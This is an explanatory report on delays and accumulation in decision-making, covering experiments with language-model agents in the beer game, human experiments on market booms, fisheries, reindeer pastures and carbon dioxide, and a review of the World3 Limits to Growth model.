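Joo and colleagues estimated β, the share of the supply line that each model counted when ordering. This share averaged 34 per cent for Sterman's players. Across the four positions, Terra counted 69 to 90 per cent, Opus 52 to 84 per cent and Sol 47 to 80 per cent. Sonnet counted 27 per cent as importer and 13 per cent as wholesaler, and at the two ends of the chain it ordered more when more was already on its way. The prompt listed the supply line every day, so β measures whether the models used the figure rather than whether they remembered it.

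*Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that reason better still undercount the supply line. The weaker models were DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1, and the stronger ones were DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5, which reason at length before answering. Each set-up played 32 games of 20 rounds. In every set-up, models undercounted the supply line and orders varied more towards the factory. Chains made up entirely of stronger models still had lower costs than chains of weaker ones, at 487 against 751 for the DeepSeek models and 567 against 642 for the GPT models.

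When a single stronger model played wholesaler, distributor or manufacturer in an otherwise weak chain, it lowered its own costs but raised the total above that of the all-weak chain. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to short-sightedness combined with self-interest, though the self-interest was partly built in, because each model's task was to minimize its own costs. The finding is not settled. *LLM-based Agents in Supply Chain Games* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026), a separate study, found that adding a more capable model to a chain of Llama models improved both stability and total performance.

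Models that share a human bias are still poor stand-ins for people. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025) tested older models on nine published experiments on management decisions, including a version of the beer game. The models usually reproduced the direction of the human effects but not the spread of human behaviour. Jiang and colleagues' comparison of game records shows the same gap. The median order variance was 12 to 23 for models and 20 to 31 for two groups of people, but the human means were in the thousands because a few players ordered wildly.

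### The same demand, a different outcome

A language model's output is partly random, so the same question can get different answers. Long and colleagues ran a 25-week game 30 times with each of three models, keeping the customers' orders and the prompts identical.

| Model | Average cost | Worst run | Standard deviation, as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | $3,927 | $8,644 | 45% |
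| Llama 4 Maverick | $4,026 | $8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen | $1,585 | $2,847 | 26% |

With Qwen, the retailer's orders barely differed between runs, but the distributor's and factory's differed a great deal, and the differences grew as the weeks passed. Long and colleagues call this growth the agent bullwhip. It concerns differences between identical games, unlike the ordinary bullwhip effect, which concerns swings within one game. The agent bullwhip persisted when customers ordered exactly 4 cases every week, so the models themselves must have caused it.

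Long and colleagues explain it with a simplified chain in which each company aims for a stock of m weeks' expected demand, counting what is on order. The forecast moves by a fraction θ towards each new order, as in Sterman's rule. Suppose the retailer happens to order one case more in one run than in another. The wholesaler's forecast rises by θ and its target by mθ, so it orders 1 + mθ extra cases, and cuts back later. Over time, each step up the chain multiplies the variance of orders by at least

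Γ = 1 + 2mθ + 2m²θ²/(2 − θ).

With m = 4 and a cautious θ of 0.1, Γ is about 1.97. Each company also adds randomness of its own, and if all four add the same amount, the variance between runs is at least 14 times as large at the factory as at the retailer. The model omits the rule that orders cannot be negative, so this figure illustrates the mechanism but does not predict the size of the amplification.

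Long and colleagues asked the models for each order repeatedly and took the most common of 10 replies, and of 100. This should have helped if the only problem were random noise in the answers, but the runs still diverged. They conclude that the models lack a stable ordering rule, so repeated questions reproduce the same faulty reasoning.

Amar also found that replaying a game could give very different results. With GPT-6 Luna and identical customer demand, the amplification at the top of the chain changed from 8 to 134 in one case. A fire at the supplier seemed to make no difference to the factory's swings in one set of games and to multiply them by six in the other. Amar concludes that the three demand sequences she used were far too few. The software also recorded an order of zero whenever a request to a model failed. This happened to 22 of DeepSeek's 288 requests in the first round, and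 without a separate count of failures they would have looked like decisions.

### Caps, shared figures and training

Long and colleagues capped each model's total spending at twice total customer demand. In the 25-week game, the cap cut Qwen's average cost by 22 per cent and the cost of its worst run by 45 per cent, and it halved the variation between runs. The cap works by preventing panic buying. But setting it requires a good estimate of total demand beforehand, and Long and colleagues acknowledge that a cap set too tight would block the response to a real shock.

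Telling every model the current customer demand lowered costs by 7 to 38 per cent. Adding five weeks of history and an analysis of its volatility cut GPT-4o mini's costs by 69 per cent, but newer models did worse with these additions than with the current figure alone. Information about stocks and outstanding orders helped little and often made the swings larger.

Jiang and colleagues found the opposite. Showing every model the whole chain's stocks and backlogs reduced swings in every set-up and cut the cost of the all-GPT-5 chain from 567 to 412. But they also changed the instructions. Models without the shared figures were told to rely solely on their own position, while models with them were told to make "globally optimal decisions". The new goal may account for some of the gain.

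Small changes in the prompt's wording can also affect costs. When Long and colleagues asked the models to minimize a weighted average of backlog and holding costs instead of total costs, GPT-4o mini's costs fell by 44 per cent. They call the effect on advanced models negligible, but in their results Qwen's cost rose from $728 to $1,236.

Further training worked best. Long and colleagues had Qwen play groups of simulated games with random demand, then adjusted the model to favour decisions that led to lower costs than in the other games in the group. On the standard game, its average cost fell from $1,585 to $952, and the cost of its worst run fell from $2,847 to $1,353. When they trained a separate model for each position on only that position's costs, the supply chain did worse than with no training. The successful version also scored each decision by its own position's later costs, so the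 advantage seems to come from one model learning from all four positions.

### Acting on a warning that may be wrong

The equations for growing gaps suggest acting on forecasts when the response delay is long. Joo and colleagues tested how well models do this. They placed a port between the overseas factory and the importer. A warning on day 11 gave a typhoon a 50 per cent chance of closing the port for three days from day 17. An update on day 15 raised the probability to 70 per cent or lowered it to 30. All these probabilities were accurate. Orders took four days to arrive, so only those placed by day 12 could get through before the port closed.

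Joo and colleagues ran every chain on the same ten sequences of customer demand, with and without warnings. They compared the models with textbook rules under which only the importer stocked up, either by the full expected shortage or by half of it.

| Chain | Extra units ordered, days 11 to 15, when the update raised the risk | Change in expected cost from having warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook rule, half the expected shortage | 7.0 | −7.8 |
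| Textbook rule, full expected shortage | 14.0 | −2.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 12.5 | +17.0 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 25.7 | +26.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46.8 | +61.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 33.1 | +169.4 |

The warnings made every model's chain more expensive on average. Costs rose on all ten demand sequences for Opus and Sonnet, while the average increases for Terra and Sol were small enough to be chance. False alarms caused between 44 and 90 per cent of the increases, but the warnings didn't lower any model's average costs even when the port did close.

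One reason is that the retailers and wholesalers also stocked up, although the port did not supply them directly. In the simulations with textbook rules, this drained the importer's stock just before the closure, and a warning never helped when all four companies reacted to it. Sonnet's chain also kept ordering heavily while the port was shut, and the importer's backlog tripled.

A warning had little value in this game. Over 1,000 demand sequences, the best textbook response to it cut total cost by about 1 per cent, whereas Sonnet's response raised total cost by about 16 per cent over its ten sequences. The models had a truthful forecast and knew the delay, so their mistakes were in how much they ordered, where and when. Joo and colleagues used only one prompt wording and a low reasoning-effort setting, and they had no human players, so the experiment can't show whether people would have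 done better.

### From the game to a ministry

A ministry that takes advice from such models faces a less well-defined problem than the beer game, which has a known cost function. Models are very good at problems specified as fully as the beer game. In *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms*, Baek (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol precise mathematical descriptions of problems in stock control, queueing and product selection, and asked it to write a decision rule for each. In every class of problem, the rules on average beat the best published methods or came within 0.1 per cent of them. A company with a well-understood warehouse might therefore do better to ask a model for an ordering rule than to ask it for an order every week.

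No such description exists for most public policy, so a ministry has to decide for itself how much worse it is to regulate too late than too early. A model may also respond only weakly to that decision. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) set the cost of running out of stock at between one and 19 times the weekly cost of holding it. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, had stock left over in 74 per cent of periods at one extreme and 76 per cent at the other, while a standard formula moved from 47 to 60 per cent.

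The remedies also carry over only partly. Training needs thousands of realistic practice rounds with a reliable score, and a spending cap needs a known scale of demand. A ministry acts on one answer and can't average over thirty runs, so the worst run matters to it as much as the average. Several agencies reading the same forecast might each build their own reserve, as the retailers and wholesalers did before the typhoon.

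Most of these experiments let the model decide, whereas an official would usually treat its answer as advice. Baek, Fu and colleagues tested both arrangements with 69 people in a classroom and scored profit as a share of the most anyone could earn. People who saw a model's recommendation and its reasons, then chose the order themselves, scored 0.534. The model alone scored 0.482, and a model that took occasional guidance from a person scored 0.464. People tended to step in when the model missed something, such as an order that would never arrive. They could do so because they saw new sales figures every round, while an official may wait years to learn whether the advice was wrong.

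## Experiments on product booms, fisheries and carbon dioxide

In the beer game, customers' orders rise once and then stay level. Many real quantities instead keep growing until they reach a limit, such as the number of people who might buy a product or the amount of fodder a pasture can regrow. Researchers have put people in charge of simulated markets, fisheries and pastures to see how they handle such limits. They have also set simpler tasks, in which people only have to work out how a stock changes given its flows.

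### A market that fills up

Sales of a new product often grow exponentially because each buyer tells other people about it. Once most people who want the product have bought it, sales fall to the number needed to replace worn-out units. Atari, a video game maker, increased its sales from $35 million in 1976 to over $2 billion in 1983, but lost $539 million that year as the market became glutted.

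Paich and Sterman (1992), in *Boom, bust, and failures to learn in experimental markets*, built a computer game around this pattern. Each player runs a firm for 40 quarters, setting its price and target production capacity every quarter. Capacity moves towards the target with an average delay of a year, whether the player is building factories or closing them. Unit costs fall by 20 per cent each time the firm's total output doubles, so players are tempted to grow fast. The only competitor is a program that projects recent growth forward and charges a fixed margin over cost.

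In this market, word of mouth creates a reinforcing loop, and the shrinking pool of people who have yet to buy creates a balancing one. Paich and Sterman created five markets by varying the strength of word of mouth and the share of customers who replace the product each quarter. Strong word of mouth makes sales rise faster, peak higher and fall sooner. Sales fall further when the product is long-lasting, because few customers need to replace it.

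The players were 122 students, mostly MBA students, in a system dynamics course at MIT. Each was assigned five games, one in each market. They had ten days, saw exact results after every decision, and earned extra marks in proportion to their profits.

Paich and Sterman compared the players with a fixed rule that targets half the market, projects industry sales from their latest growth rate, adds capacity when orders exceed it, and sets the price 25 per cent above unit cost. The rule does not allow for the market filling up, but it still beat the players in 492 of 565 games. On average, the players earned less than a quarter of its profit.

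| Market | Average player | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Weak word of mouth, frequent replacement | $605 million profit | $922 million profit |
| Strong word of mouth, rare replacement | $121 million loss | $229 million profit |

The rule is stronger than Paich and Sterman's word "naive" suggests, because they searched for the settings that earned the most across all five markets, and first-time players had no such preparation. But even in the fifth game, when most players had already seen the other four markets, only 17 per cent of players beat the rule.

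One player, who faced the hardest market in the first game, kept a log. The player guessed early that the market would peak at 300,000 units a quarter. As orders exceeded expectations, the player raised the capacity target to 500,000, then to 1 million and 1.5 million, vowing each time never to add more, and then to 5 million. The firm's orders peaked at about 2.7 million in quarter 12. Its capacity peaked at 3.7 million in quarter 18, just as orders reached their lowest point, and by quarter 21 the firm had lost $475 million. This player's profits were slightly above the group's average.

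To find out where players went wrong, Paich and Sterman fitted a more general version of the rule to each player's decisions. Players barely responded to growth. When industry sales are growing by 10 per cent a quarter, the fixed rule sets its target about 32 per cent above what current sales alone would require, because new factories take a year to arrive. The average player added about 0.3 per cent. Players also responded weakly to backlogs and idle factories, so they built too little during the boom and closed too little after it. They kept prices close to the competitor's even when they couldn't fill their orders, which brought in more buyers and saturated the market sooner.

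Players improved with practice, earning 13 per cent of the rule's profit in the first game and 63 per cent in the fifth, though their profits stopped rising after the fourth. Paich and Sterman found no sign that the gap between easy and hard markets narrowed. Players had mostly learned how big the market gets. Their initial estimate of the right capacity rose from about 300,000 units to nearly 900,000, and they paid less attention to actual demand as the game went on. That approach works when the number of potential buyers is the same in every game, but it would mislead a manager who launches a different product. Fu and Gonzalez's beer-game players did learn to consider orders on the way, but they had 20 games, so five may be too few.

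Experienced executives also did poorly in an earlier game about building capacity. The 49 players in Sterman (1989), *Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making*, included company presidents and chief executives. Each player managed all of an economy's machinery factories. Those factories need machinery themselves, so ordering more capacity adds to the orders they have to fill. Total demand rose once, by 10 per cent. In the best response, capacity peaks at 630 units and settles within five periods. The average player's capacity peaked at 2,232 units, or 1,703 without one extreme case, and only four players settled the system within the game's 36 periods. Even the best player's average mismatch between demand and capacity was more than four times the smallest achievable.

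### A fishery and a pasture with one owner

Economists usually explain overfishing by the tragedy of the commons. Where anyone may fish, a fisher who holds back only leaves more for rivals, so nobody holds back. Erling Moxnes, a Norwegian specialist in system dynamics, tested whether people overfish without rivals. In *Not Only the Tragedy of the Commons* (1998), 83 people, most of them from Norway's fisheries sector, each managed a simulated, previously unfished stock to which they had exclusive rights. On average they built a fleet 60 per cent too large and reduced the stock to 15 per cent below the best level.

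Diaz Pauli and Heino (2013) report in *Ecological and evolutionary effects of harvesting* that Moxnes's participants included researchers, fishermen and bureaucrats, and that 74 per cent took more than the maximum sustainable yield, the largest catch the stock can replace indefinitely, regardless of occupation. That percentage is weak evidence on its own, because the best way to fish an untouched stock is to take more than it regrows until it reaches its most productive size. The oversized fleets are stronger evidence. Early catches are large because they include fish that accumulated over many years, and an owner who treats them as normal income will buy too many boats.

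Diaz Pauli and Heino also ran their own experiment, leaving bowls of fish-shaped sweets on coffee tables at three workplaces in Bergen. A note said that the sweets would reproduce daily if people harvested them sustainably. By the end of the eighth generation, 55 per cent of the populations were extinct, and one bowl had disappeared. About a dozen people shared each bowl, so rivalry could explain this result, though it could not explain Moxnes's. Groups with training in fisheries science did not harvest significantly less than the others, but there were only 11 groups. Groups in which someone chose to manage the stock did harvest less. Three of the five trained groups had such a person, against one of the six untrained groups, so training may have helped by making people more likely to take on that role.

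In Moxnes's second experiment, reported in *Crisis Management of a Renewable Resource*, 48 people set reindeer quotas for 12 simulated years in West Finnmark, in northern Norway. The simulation began after the animals had eaten most of the lichen they live on in winter. The participants' aim was to earn the highest long-run income. On average they earned 342 million kroner, 29 per cent of the best possible 1,184 million, and half of them earned less than a tenth of that maximum.

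Half the participants received exact figures for how fast lichen regrows at each level, and they averaged 509 million kroner, compared with 175 million for the others. Detailed information on how the lichen system works, without those figures, made no significant difference. The better players cut their quotas when they saw the lichen shrinking, but only after about a year and a half.

*Are advice adhered to?* (Moxnes, 2009) used a simpler version. A herder takes over a private pasture with 1,850 reindeer and lichen 24.4 millimetres thick. Each reindeer eats 0.004 millimetres of lichen a year, and the lichen regrows fastest, at 5 millimetres a year, when it is 30 millimetres thick. The largest sustainable herd is therefore 5 divided by 0.004, or 1,250 animals.

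A herder who immediately cuts the herd to 1,250 will still fail. Lichen 24.4 millimetres thick regrows slightly less than 5 millimetres a year, which is less than the herd eats, so it keeps thinning and regrowing more slowly. The best policy is to sell every animal in the first year, keep 1,056 in the second, and keep 1,250 from the third. On a growth curve that fits these figures, a constant herd of 1,800 eats the last of the lichen in the seventh year.

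Moxnes used this version to answer another objection, that real managers get expert advice and his earlier participants did not. Everyone in the new experiment read advice from a "populist", who recommended keeping 1,800 animals and adjusting later by trial and error. They also read advice from a second adviser, who recommended the best policy. This was either an "activist", who blamed greed and lax regulation, or a "systems analyst", who explained that grazing had exceeded lichen growth and had to fall below it for a while. The instructions described all the advisers as experts and did not indicate who was right. The table shows the average lichen thickness in year ten, in millimetres. The best policy gives 30.

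| Participants | No second adviser | Activist | Systems analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military staff on a logistics course | | 22 | 13 |
| New master's students | 12 | 27 | 17 |
| Master's students after 9 to 15 hours on stocks and flows | | 25 | 23 |

The "no second adviser" group received no advice at all. Advice improved the results, but only about 8 per cent of the participants who received it sold the whole herd in the first year. The average first-year herd was 1,701 without advice, 1,450 with the systems analyst and 1,240 with the activist. Even 1,240 is almost the largest herd the pasture could support at its best. The activist did not explain how lichen grows, yet the activist's arguments worked better overall than the systems analyst's correct explanation. The explanation seemed to help mainly people who had studied stocks and flows, although the groups were small and several of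 the differences could be due to chance.

Numbers seem to help more reliably than explanations. In *Do Numerical Simulation and Optimization Results Improve Management?*, 64 students set quotas for two species of fish in a simulated Barents Sea, and those given numerical advice from computer models managed better. In *Not only the tragedy of the commons*, a later article that shares its main title with his fishery study, Moxnes (2000) summarizes four such experiments and argues that people manage stocks with rules suited to a steady flow, such as a fixed annual income. He suggests showing managers the net growth rate, or how much the stock gained or lost after the harvest. A herder who sees that figure knows at once whether the herd is too large for the lichen, whatever its size last year.

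### Working out a stock from its flows

People can make many kinds of mistake in the fishery and pasture experiments. In the bathtub task, they only have to sketch the water level in a bath from a graph of the water flowing in and out. In the department-store task, they see a graph of how many customers enter and leave each minute, and say when the store held the most customers. The answer is the moment when the number leaving overtakes the number entering, because until then the store is still filling. When Sterman gave this task to MIT students, fewer than half answered correctly. A common mistake is to pick the minute when the most people entered, or when the gap between the two lines was widest.

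Sterman and Booth Sweeney (2007), in *Understanding Public Complacency About Climate Change*, applied the same idea to carbon dioxide. They gave 212 MIT graduate students a passage from a United Nations climate science report explaining how the gas accumulates, and a scenario in which its concentration rises slowly to 400 parts per million and levels off by 2100. The students, who knew that emissions were about twice removals, estimated how much carbon dioxide the oceans and plants would remove each year and then drew the emissions they thought would fit the scenario.

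For the concentration to level off, emissions have to fall until they equal removals. Yet 84 per cent of the students drew paths that contradicted this, and nearly two-thirds drew emissions that stayed above removals even after the concentration had stopped rising. In a typical drawing, emissions rose a little and flattened out, like the concentration. Three-fifths of the students had degrees in science, engineering or mathematics, so a lack of technical training doesn't explain the result.

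The mistake is to assume that a stock follows the same pattern over time as its inflow. The assumption often seems to work because both rise while the inflow is growing. For example, a government's debt and annual deficit can both rise for decades. But when the deficit starts to shrink, the debt keeps rising, and it falls only once the government runs a surplus.

This mistake makes it seem safe to wait and see on climate change. Suppose that emissions are 10 units a year and removals are 5, so the stock of carbon dioxide grows by 5 a year. The stock is now 100, and serious harm to people begins at 150. Someone who believes that the stock follows the flow will plan to act when it reaches 150, in ten years, and expect the trouble to stop there. But if it takes 20 years to bring emissions steadily down from 10 to 5, another 50 units will accumulate, and the stock will stop at 200. To stop at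 150, the cuts must start now. This example ignores the fact that real removals change with the concentration. Waiting to see is sensible when the response is quick, as when someone takes a whistling kettle off the stove.

In an earlier study, Sterman and Booth Sweeney found that many people expected temperatures to peak as soon as emissions did. Even more thought that holding emissions near current rates would stabilize the climate. The researchers suggest that such beliefs, more than indifference to the future or doubts about the science, may explain why the public accepts delay. The drawings alone don't establish this, because people can understand accumulation and still prefer to wait, either because early cuts are expensive or because they expect better technology.

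The wording of the task may also explain some of the errors. The instructions asked for "likely" future emissions given the scenario, so some students may have drawn what they expected governments to do instead of what the scenario required. But the students had just estimated removals for the same scenario, and the earlier study found similar errors. Lack of effort is another possible explanation, since nothing depended on the answers, but Paich and Sterman's players did poorly even with marks at stake.

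A third possible explanation for the errors is the use of graphs. In *Why Don't Well-Educated Adults Understand Accumulation?* (2009), Matthew Cronin, Cleotilde Gonzalez and Sterman concluded that neither trouble reading graphs, nor unfamiliar settings, nor poor motivation accounts for the errors. *Improving Stock-Flow Reasoning With Verbal Formats* (Fischer, Degen and Funke, 2015) found that people do better when the problem is presented in words. The format probably explains some of the errors but not most of them. Most of Moxnes's herders kept too many reindeer even though they did not have to draw anything and saw the lichen thin year by year.

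Moxnes notes that many brief attempts to correct the error by teaching people the structure of a problem have had poor results, and that long projects in which decision-makers help build the model may do better. Sterman (2011), in *Communicating Climate Change Risks in a Skeptical World*, argues that scientists would advise governments on the climate more effectively if they understood how their audience pictures the problem.

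### Which AI stocks drain

Whether it is safe to wait and see about AI depends partly on how fast the relevant stock can shrink, and some AI stocks hardly shrink at all. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers its developer sets in training, can run the model. Once a developer publishes the weights, people copy them, and deleting the original file does not remove the copies. The number of capable models in circulation can therefore only rise, or stay level if publication stops completely. The same is true of stolen weights and published training methods, so decisions about these stocks have to come before release.

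At the other extreme, a developer whose model runs only on its own computers can switch off access for one customer or for everyone within hours, so a government can reasonably let people use the model and step in if something goes wrong. This approach works less well as hospitals and companies come to depend on the model, because switching it off then does harm too.

Computer chips are in between, since they wear out or become obsolete over several years. Suppose chips last five years and sales have doubled every year. The chips in use then amount to about 1.9 times the latest year's sales. If a government froze annual sales at that level, the number in use would keep rising for four years, to five times annual sales, or about 2.6 times the number when the freeze began. An official who expected the freeze to hold computing power constant would be making the same mistake as the students who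 drew flat emissions.

A stock that can't drain may still become less harmful. If a published model is good at finding flaws in software, the danger falls as companies repair those flaws, even though every copy of the model still exists. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon is a harder case, because it can take years to develop and distribute a vaccine.

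## The Limits to Growth model

Moxnes's herders each managed a single pasture. World3, a computer model from MIT, applies the same ideas to the whole world and simulates population, industry, farming, resources and pollution from 1900 to 2100. In most of its runs, growth ends in overshoot and collapse. World3 is the best-known attempt to look ahead with system dynamics, and researchers have had fifty years to compare its results with what happened.

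Forrester wrote World2, the forerunner of the Limits to Growth model, after attending a 1970 meeting of the Club of Rome, an informal group of businesspeople and scientists worried about the long-term future. He sketched the model of the world economy on the flight home and had it running a few weeks later, as Brian Hayes recounts in *Computation and the Human Predicament* (American Scientist, 2012). Forrester's former student Dennis Meadows then led the team that built World3 for the Club. Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens presented the results in *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which has sold ten million copies.

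### What the model contains

World3 has five sectors, each with its own main stock: people, industrial capital (factories and machines), farmland, nonrenewable resources, and long-lasting pollution. Hayes, who rewrote the program line by line, found about 150 equations, of which 12 track stocks and 21 track flows. The rest calculate quantities such as the effect of health care on life expectancy. The equations rely on more than 400 constants and table values, which the modellers had to supply. The model uses world averages throughout, and a single resource stock represents oil, iron and every other mineral.

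Two reinforcing loops drive growth. More people have more children, and more factories produce more output, some of which is used to build new factories. Several balancing loops eventually stop this growth, and two of them matter most in the published runs.

In the model, industry uses up the best ores and fuels first, so it has to put more capital into mines and wells to get the same amount out. *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality* (Turner, 2008) reports that extraction takes 5 per cent of industrial capital until nearly half the resources are gone, and 60 per cent when a quarter of them remain.

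A simple example with round numbers shows why this stops growth. Suppose the world has 100 units of capital, every three units outside extraction make one unit of goods a year, and people reinvest 30 per cent of those goods. If capital lasts 15 years, about 6.7 units wear out each year. With 5 per cent of the capital in extraction, the other 95 units produce 9.5 units of new capital, and the stock grows by 2.8. With 60 per cent in extraction, new capital falls to 4 units and the stock shrinks by 2.7. Growth stops when extraction takes a third of all capital. Beyond that share, the reinforcing loop runs backwards, because less capital makes fewer goods and leaves less to reinvest.

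The other loop works through pollution, which lowers harvests and shortens lives, but only after about 20 years. Meadows, Randers and Meadows report in *A Synopsis*, a summary of the book's 2004 update, that world industrial output doubled about every 19 years between 1930 and 2000. If pollution grows at the same pace, factories' annual emissions will have roughly doubled by the time any given year's emissions cause harm. The size of that harm is largely guesswork. The 1972 team assumed that ten times the 1970 level of pollution would barely affect life expectancy and that a hundred times would affect it greatly. They kept this guess because other plausible curves produced the same general behaviour in the model.

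According to the 2004 synopsis, overshoot requires fast growth or change, a limit, and a delay or mistake in noticing the limit and responding to it. The delay can come from inattention, bad data, a false theory, deliberate deception, or momentum that keeps a system from stopping quickly. The beer game also meets these conditions, because a single jump counts as fast change. In 1972 the team compared the world to a car whose blindfolded driver steers by a passenger's instructions and can manage only at low speed.

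### The standard run

The standard run assumes that people go on behaving as they had since 1900. Up to 1970 it roughly matches history, with population rising from 1.6 to 3.5 billion. In 1970, about 95 per cent of the resources that existed in 1900 are still in the ground, enough for 250 years at the 1970 rate of use.

Growing use makes a supply run out sooner. If use grows at a rate r, a supply that would last S years at today's level of use lasts only ln(1 + rS)/r years. At 4 per cent a year, roughly the rate Turner mentions for the model, a 250-year supply lasts 60 years and a 500-year supply lasts 76, so doubling the resources adds only 16 years.

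The warning also comes late. At 4 per cent growth, half the resources are gone by about 2014 and three-quarters by about 2023. The share of capital used for extraction stays at 5 per cent for more than a century, then rises to 60 per cent in about nine years. In the full model the change is slower, because resource use falls along with industrial output. The change comes similarly late in a run from *Beyond the Limits* (1992), the book's first update. Industrial output grows twentyfold between 1900 and 1990 while using only a fifth of the resources, yet food production starts to fall after 2015.

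In the standard run, investment eventually fails to keep up with depreciation, and industry shrinks. Farms and hospitals, which depend on industry for fertilizer, fuel and machines, decline with it. Population keeps rising for a while, because many people are still young, until hunger and poor health care raise the death rate. Meadows and colleagues left the vertical scales off their graphs and wrote that the exact timing meant nothing, but they said with some confidence that growth would stop by 2100 without a major change in the system.

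They then gave the model better technology, introduced in 1975.

| Changes to the standard run | What ends growth |
|---|---|
| None | Resource depletion |
| Twice the resources | Pollution |
| Twice the resources; recycling cuts resource use per unit of output to a quarter | Pollution |
| As above, and pollution per unit of output falls to a quarter | Food shortage |
| As above, and farm yields double | Pollution, because output grows so much |
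| As above, and everyone has perfect birth control | All three together |

Each improvement in the table happens once. If pollution per unit of output falls to a quarter, output can double twice before total pollution returns to its original level. In the run with doubled yields, industry soon produces four times as much, which uses up the gain. The result is milder when technology keeps improving. *Update to limits to growth* (Herrington, 2021) describes a run from the 2004 version in which technology improves by 4 per cent a year. Living standards still decline, because the technology becomes expensive, but nothing collapses. Economists have objected that scarcity would raise prices, which would drive continuing progress of this kind.

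### Acting in 1975 or in 2000

In another run, starting in 1975, couples have perfect birth control and want two children on average, and people stop expanding industry once it provides the 1975 level of output per person. They also cut resource use and pollution per unit of output by three quarters, spend more on food and services, protect the soil and build machines that last longer. Population still grows for decades because so many people are young, but it levels off, and nothing collapses before 2100.

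When the same policies start in 2000 instead of 1975, food and resources run short before 2100. During the 25-year delay, the world uses about as many resources as it would have used from 1975 to 2100 if the policies had started in 1975, so its average yearly use is about five times as high.

The two runs differ only in their starting date, so the delay explains their different outcomes. But how much a delay matters depends on the other assumptions. The 2004 synopsis compares the same kind of policies started in 2002 and in 1982. With the later start, nearly eight billion people live well. With the earlier start, population levels off just above six billion, with less pollution and slightly higher welfare. Neither run ends in collapse. The 2002 start was early enough, although a 2000 start was too late in the 1972 book, because the newer run assumed continually improving technology and twice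 the resources. Waiting 20 years could therefore lead to anything from a somewhat lower standard of living to collapse, depending on how large the limits are.

The Club of Rome's summary of the book quotes its authors as saying that overshoot from decision delay is "easily solvable if human society decided to act". World3 doesn't support the word "easily", because it contains no politics. When the team first tested limits on births, they set aside whether any government could introduce them. They also wrote in the 1972 book that political and social institutions almost never change ahead of a need, only in response to one. If so, the part of the delay that people could shorten would be the hardest to shorten. They gave no systematic evidence for this claim, and the history of actual laws is a better test of it than the model.

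### Comparisons with data

Turner compared data for 1970 to 2000 with three runs from the 1972 book. The standard run fitted best, and did so again in his 2012 and 2014 updates. The other two runs assumed either sweeping new technology from 1975 or new technology plus limits on growth from the same year. His result therefore mainly shows that the world did not adopt those policies. He left out the run with doubled resources, which assumes no policy changes and ends in a pollution crisis.

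Herrington included it. She compared data on ten variables, ending between 2015 and 2020, with four runs of the 2004 version of the model. The table gives the gap between model and data for some of these variables at the latest date available. Human welfare is an index that combines life expectancy, education and income. The ecological footprint measures the land needed to produce what people consume and absorb their waste.

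| | Standard run | Twice the resources | Plus steady technological progress | Plus limits on growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | −6% | −5% | −5% | −11% |
| Death rate | +15% | +8% | +6% | +11% |
| Food per person | −15% | −14% | −12% | −10% |
| Human welfare | −4% | −2% | −1% | −1% |
| Ecological footprint | +15% | +19% | +18% | +13% |
| Times among the closest fits | 4 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Later this century | Collapse from resource depletion | Collapse from pollution | Moderate decline | Stable, no collapse |

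The counts add up to more than ten because Herrington credited every run that tied. The standard run no longer came first. The two runs that did best both show growth stopping within about a decade of 2020, followed by collapse in one and a gentle decline in the other.

Small differences decided several of the counts. For human welfare, all four runs were within 4 per cent of the data. The run with steady technological progress counted as the closest fit because its recent rate of change was off by 40 per cent, inside Herrington's cut-off of 50, while two others were off by 62 and 67. Herrington notes that another year of data could reverse such a result, and that the runs do not diverge much until 2020.

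### Why the runs look alike for so long

The late divergence follows from how World3 works. If two worlds are identical except that one has twice the resources of the other, both put 5 per cent of their capital into extraction until the one with fewer resources has used about half of them. Until then, their factories, farms and populations grow in exactly the same way. In the simple calculation with 4 per cent growth, this lasts until about 2014. A researcher with perfect figures for population, food and industry up to 2000 could not have told which world they came from, although one would reach its limit some 16 years before the other.

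Measuring resources directly could distinguish the standard run from the run with twice the resources, but nobody knows how much was in the ground to begin with. Turner therefore had to use high and low estimates. Herrington expressed each run's resources as a fraction of the 1900 stock, and on this scale she reports the same curve for both runs. Her comparison could not distinguish them by their initial resources, the only assumption on which they differ.

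More generally, a balancing loop has little effect while a system is far from its limit. Data from the growth phase therefore test the reinforcing loops, and few people doubted that population and industry were growing. A model that fits these data still deserves more trust about what follows than one that got the growth wrong. But a good fit provides very little evidence about where the limit is, whether a decline would occur or how steeply it would begin. This is a serious problem for anyone setting an advance trigger, because a trigger needs an estimate of the limit, and decades of accurate data on growth may not provide one.

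### Refitting the model

In *Recalibration of limits to growth*, Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023) calibrated the model, choosing its numbers so that its output matched past data instead of only comparing the two. They fitted 35 parameters of the 2004 version to eight data series, covering population, industrial output, food, pollution, resources, services, human welfare and the ecological footprint. Most of the series went back 50 years. They used carbon dioxide concentration for pollution and fossil fuel consumption for resources.

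Their program tried values from half to one and a half times each parameter's starting value, kept the set with the smallest overall error, and repeated the search around it. The error was 18 per cent lower than in the standard run. The fit improved for five series and got worse for food, resources and human welfare. These are some of the parameters that changed.

| Parameter | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
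| Lifetime of industrial capital | 2 years | 15.2 years |
| Delay before pollution takes effect | 20 years | 116 years |
| Time to develop urban and industrial land | 10 years | 0.5 years |
| Time to notice a food shortage | 2 years | 0.6 years |
| Share of working-age people in the labour force | 75% | 102% |
| Resources in 1900 (standard run = 1) | 1 | 1.3 |

With the new numbers, the model still overshoots and collapses. Food and population peak a little higher and a few years later than in the standard run, and pollution peaks about 50 years later. With the longer delay for pollution, resources are the limit that the simulated world reaches first, and their depletion causes the collapse between 2024 and 2030.

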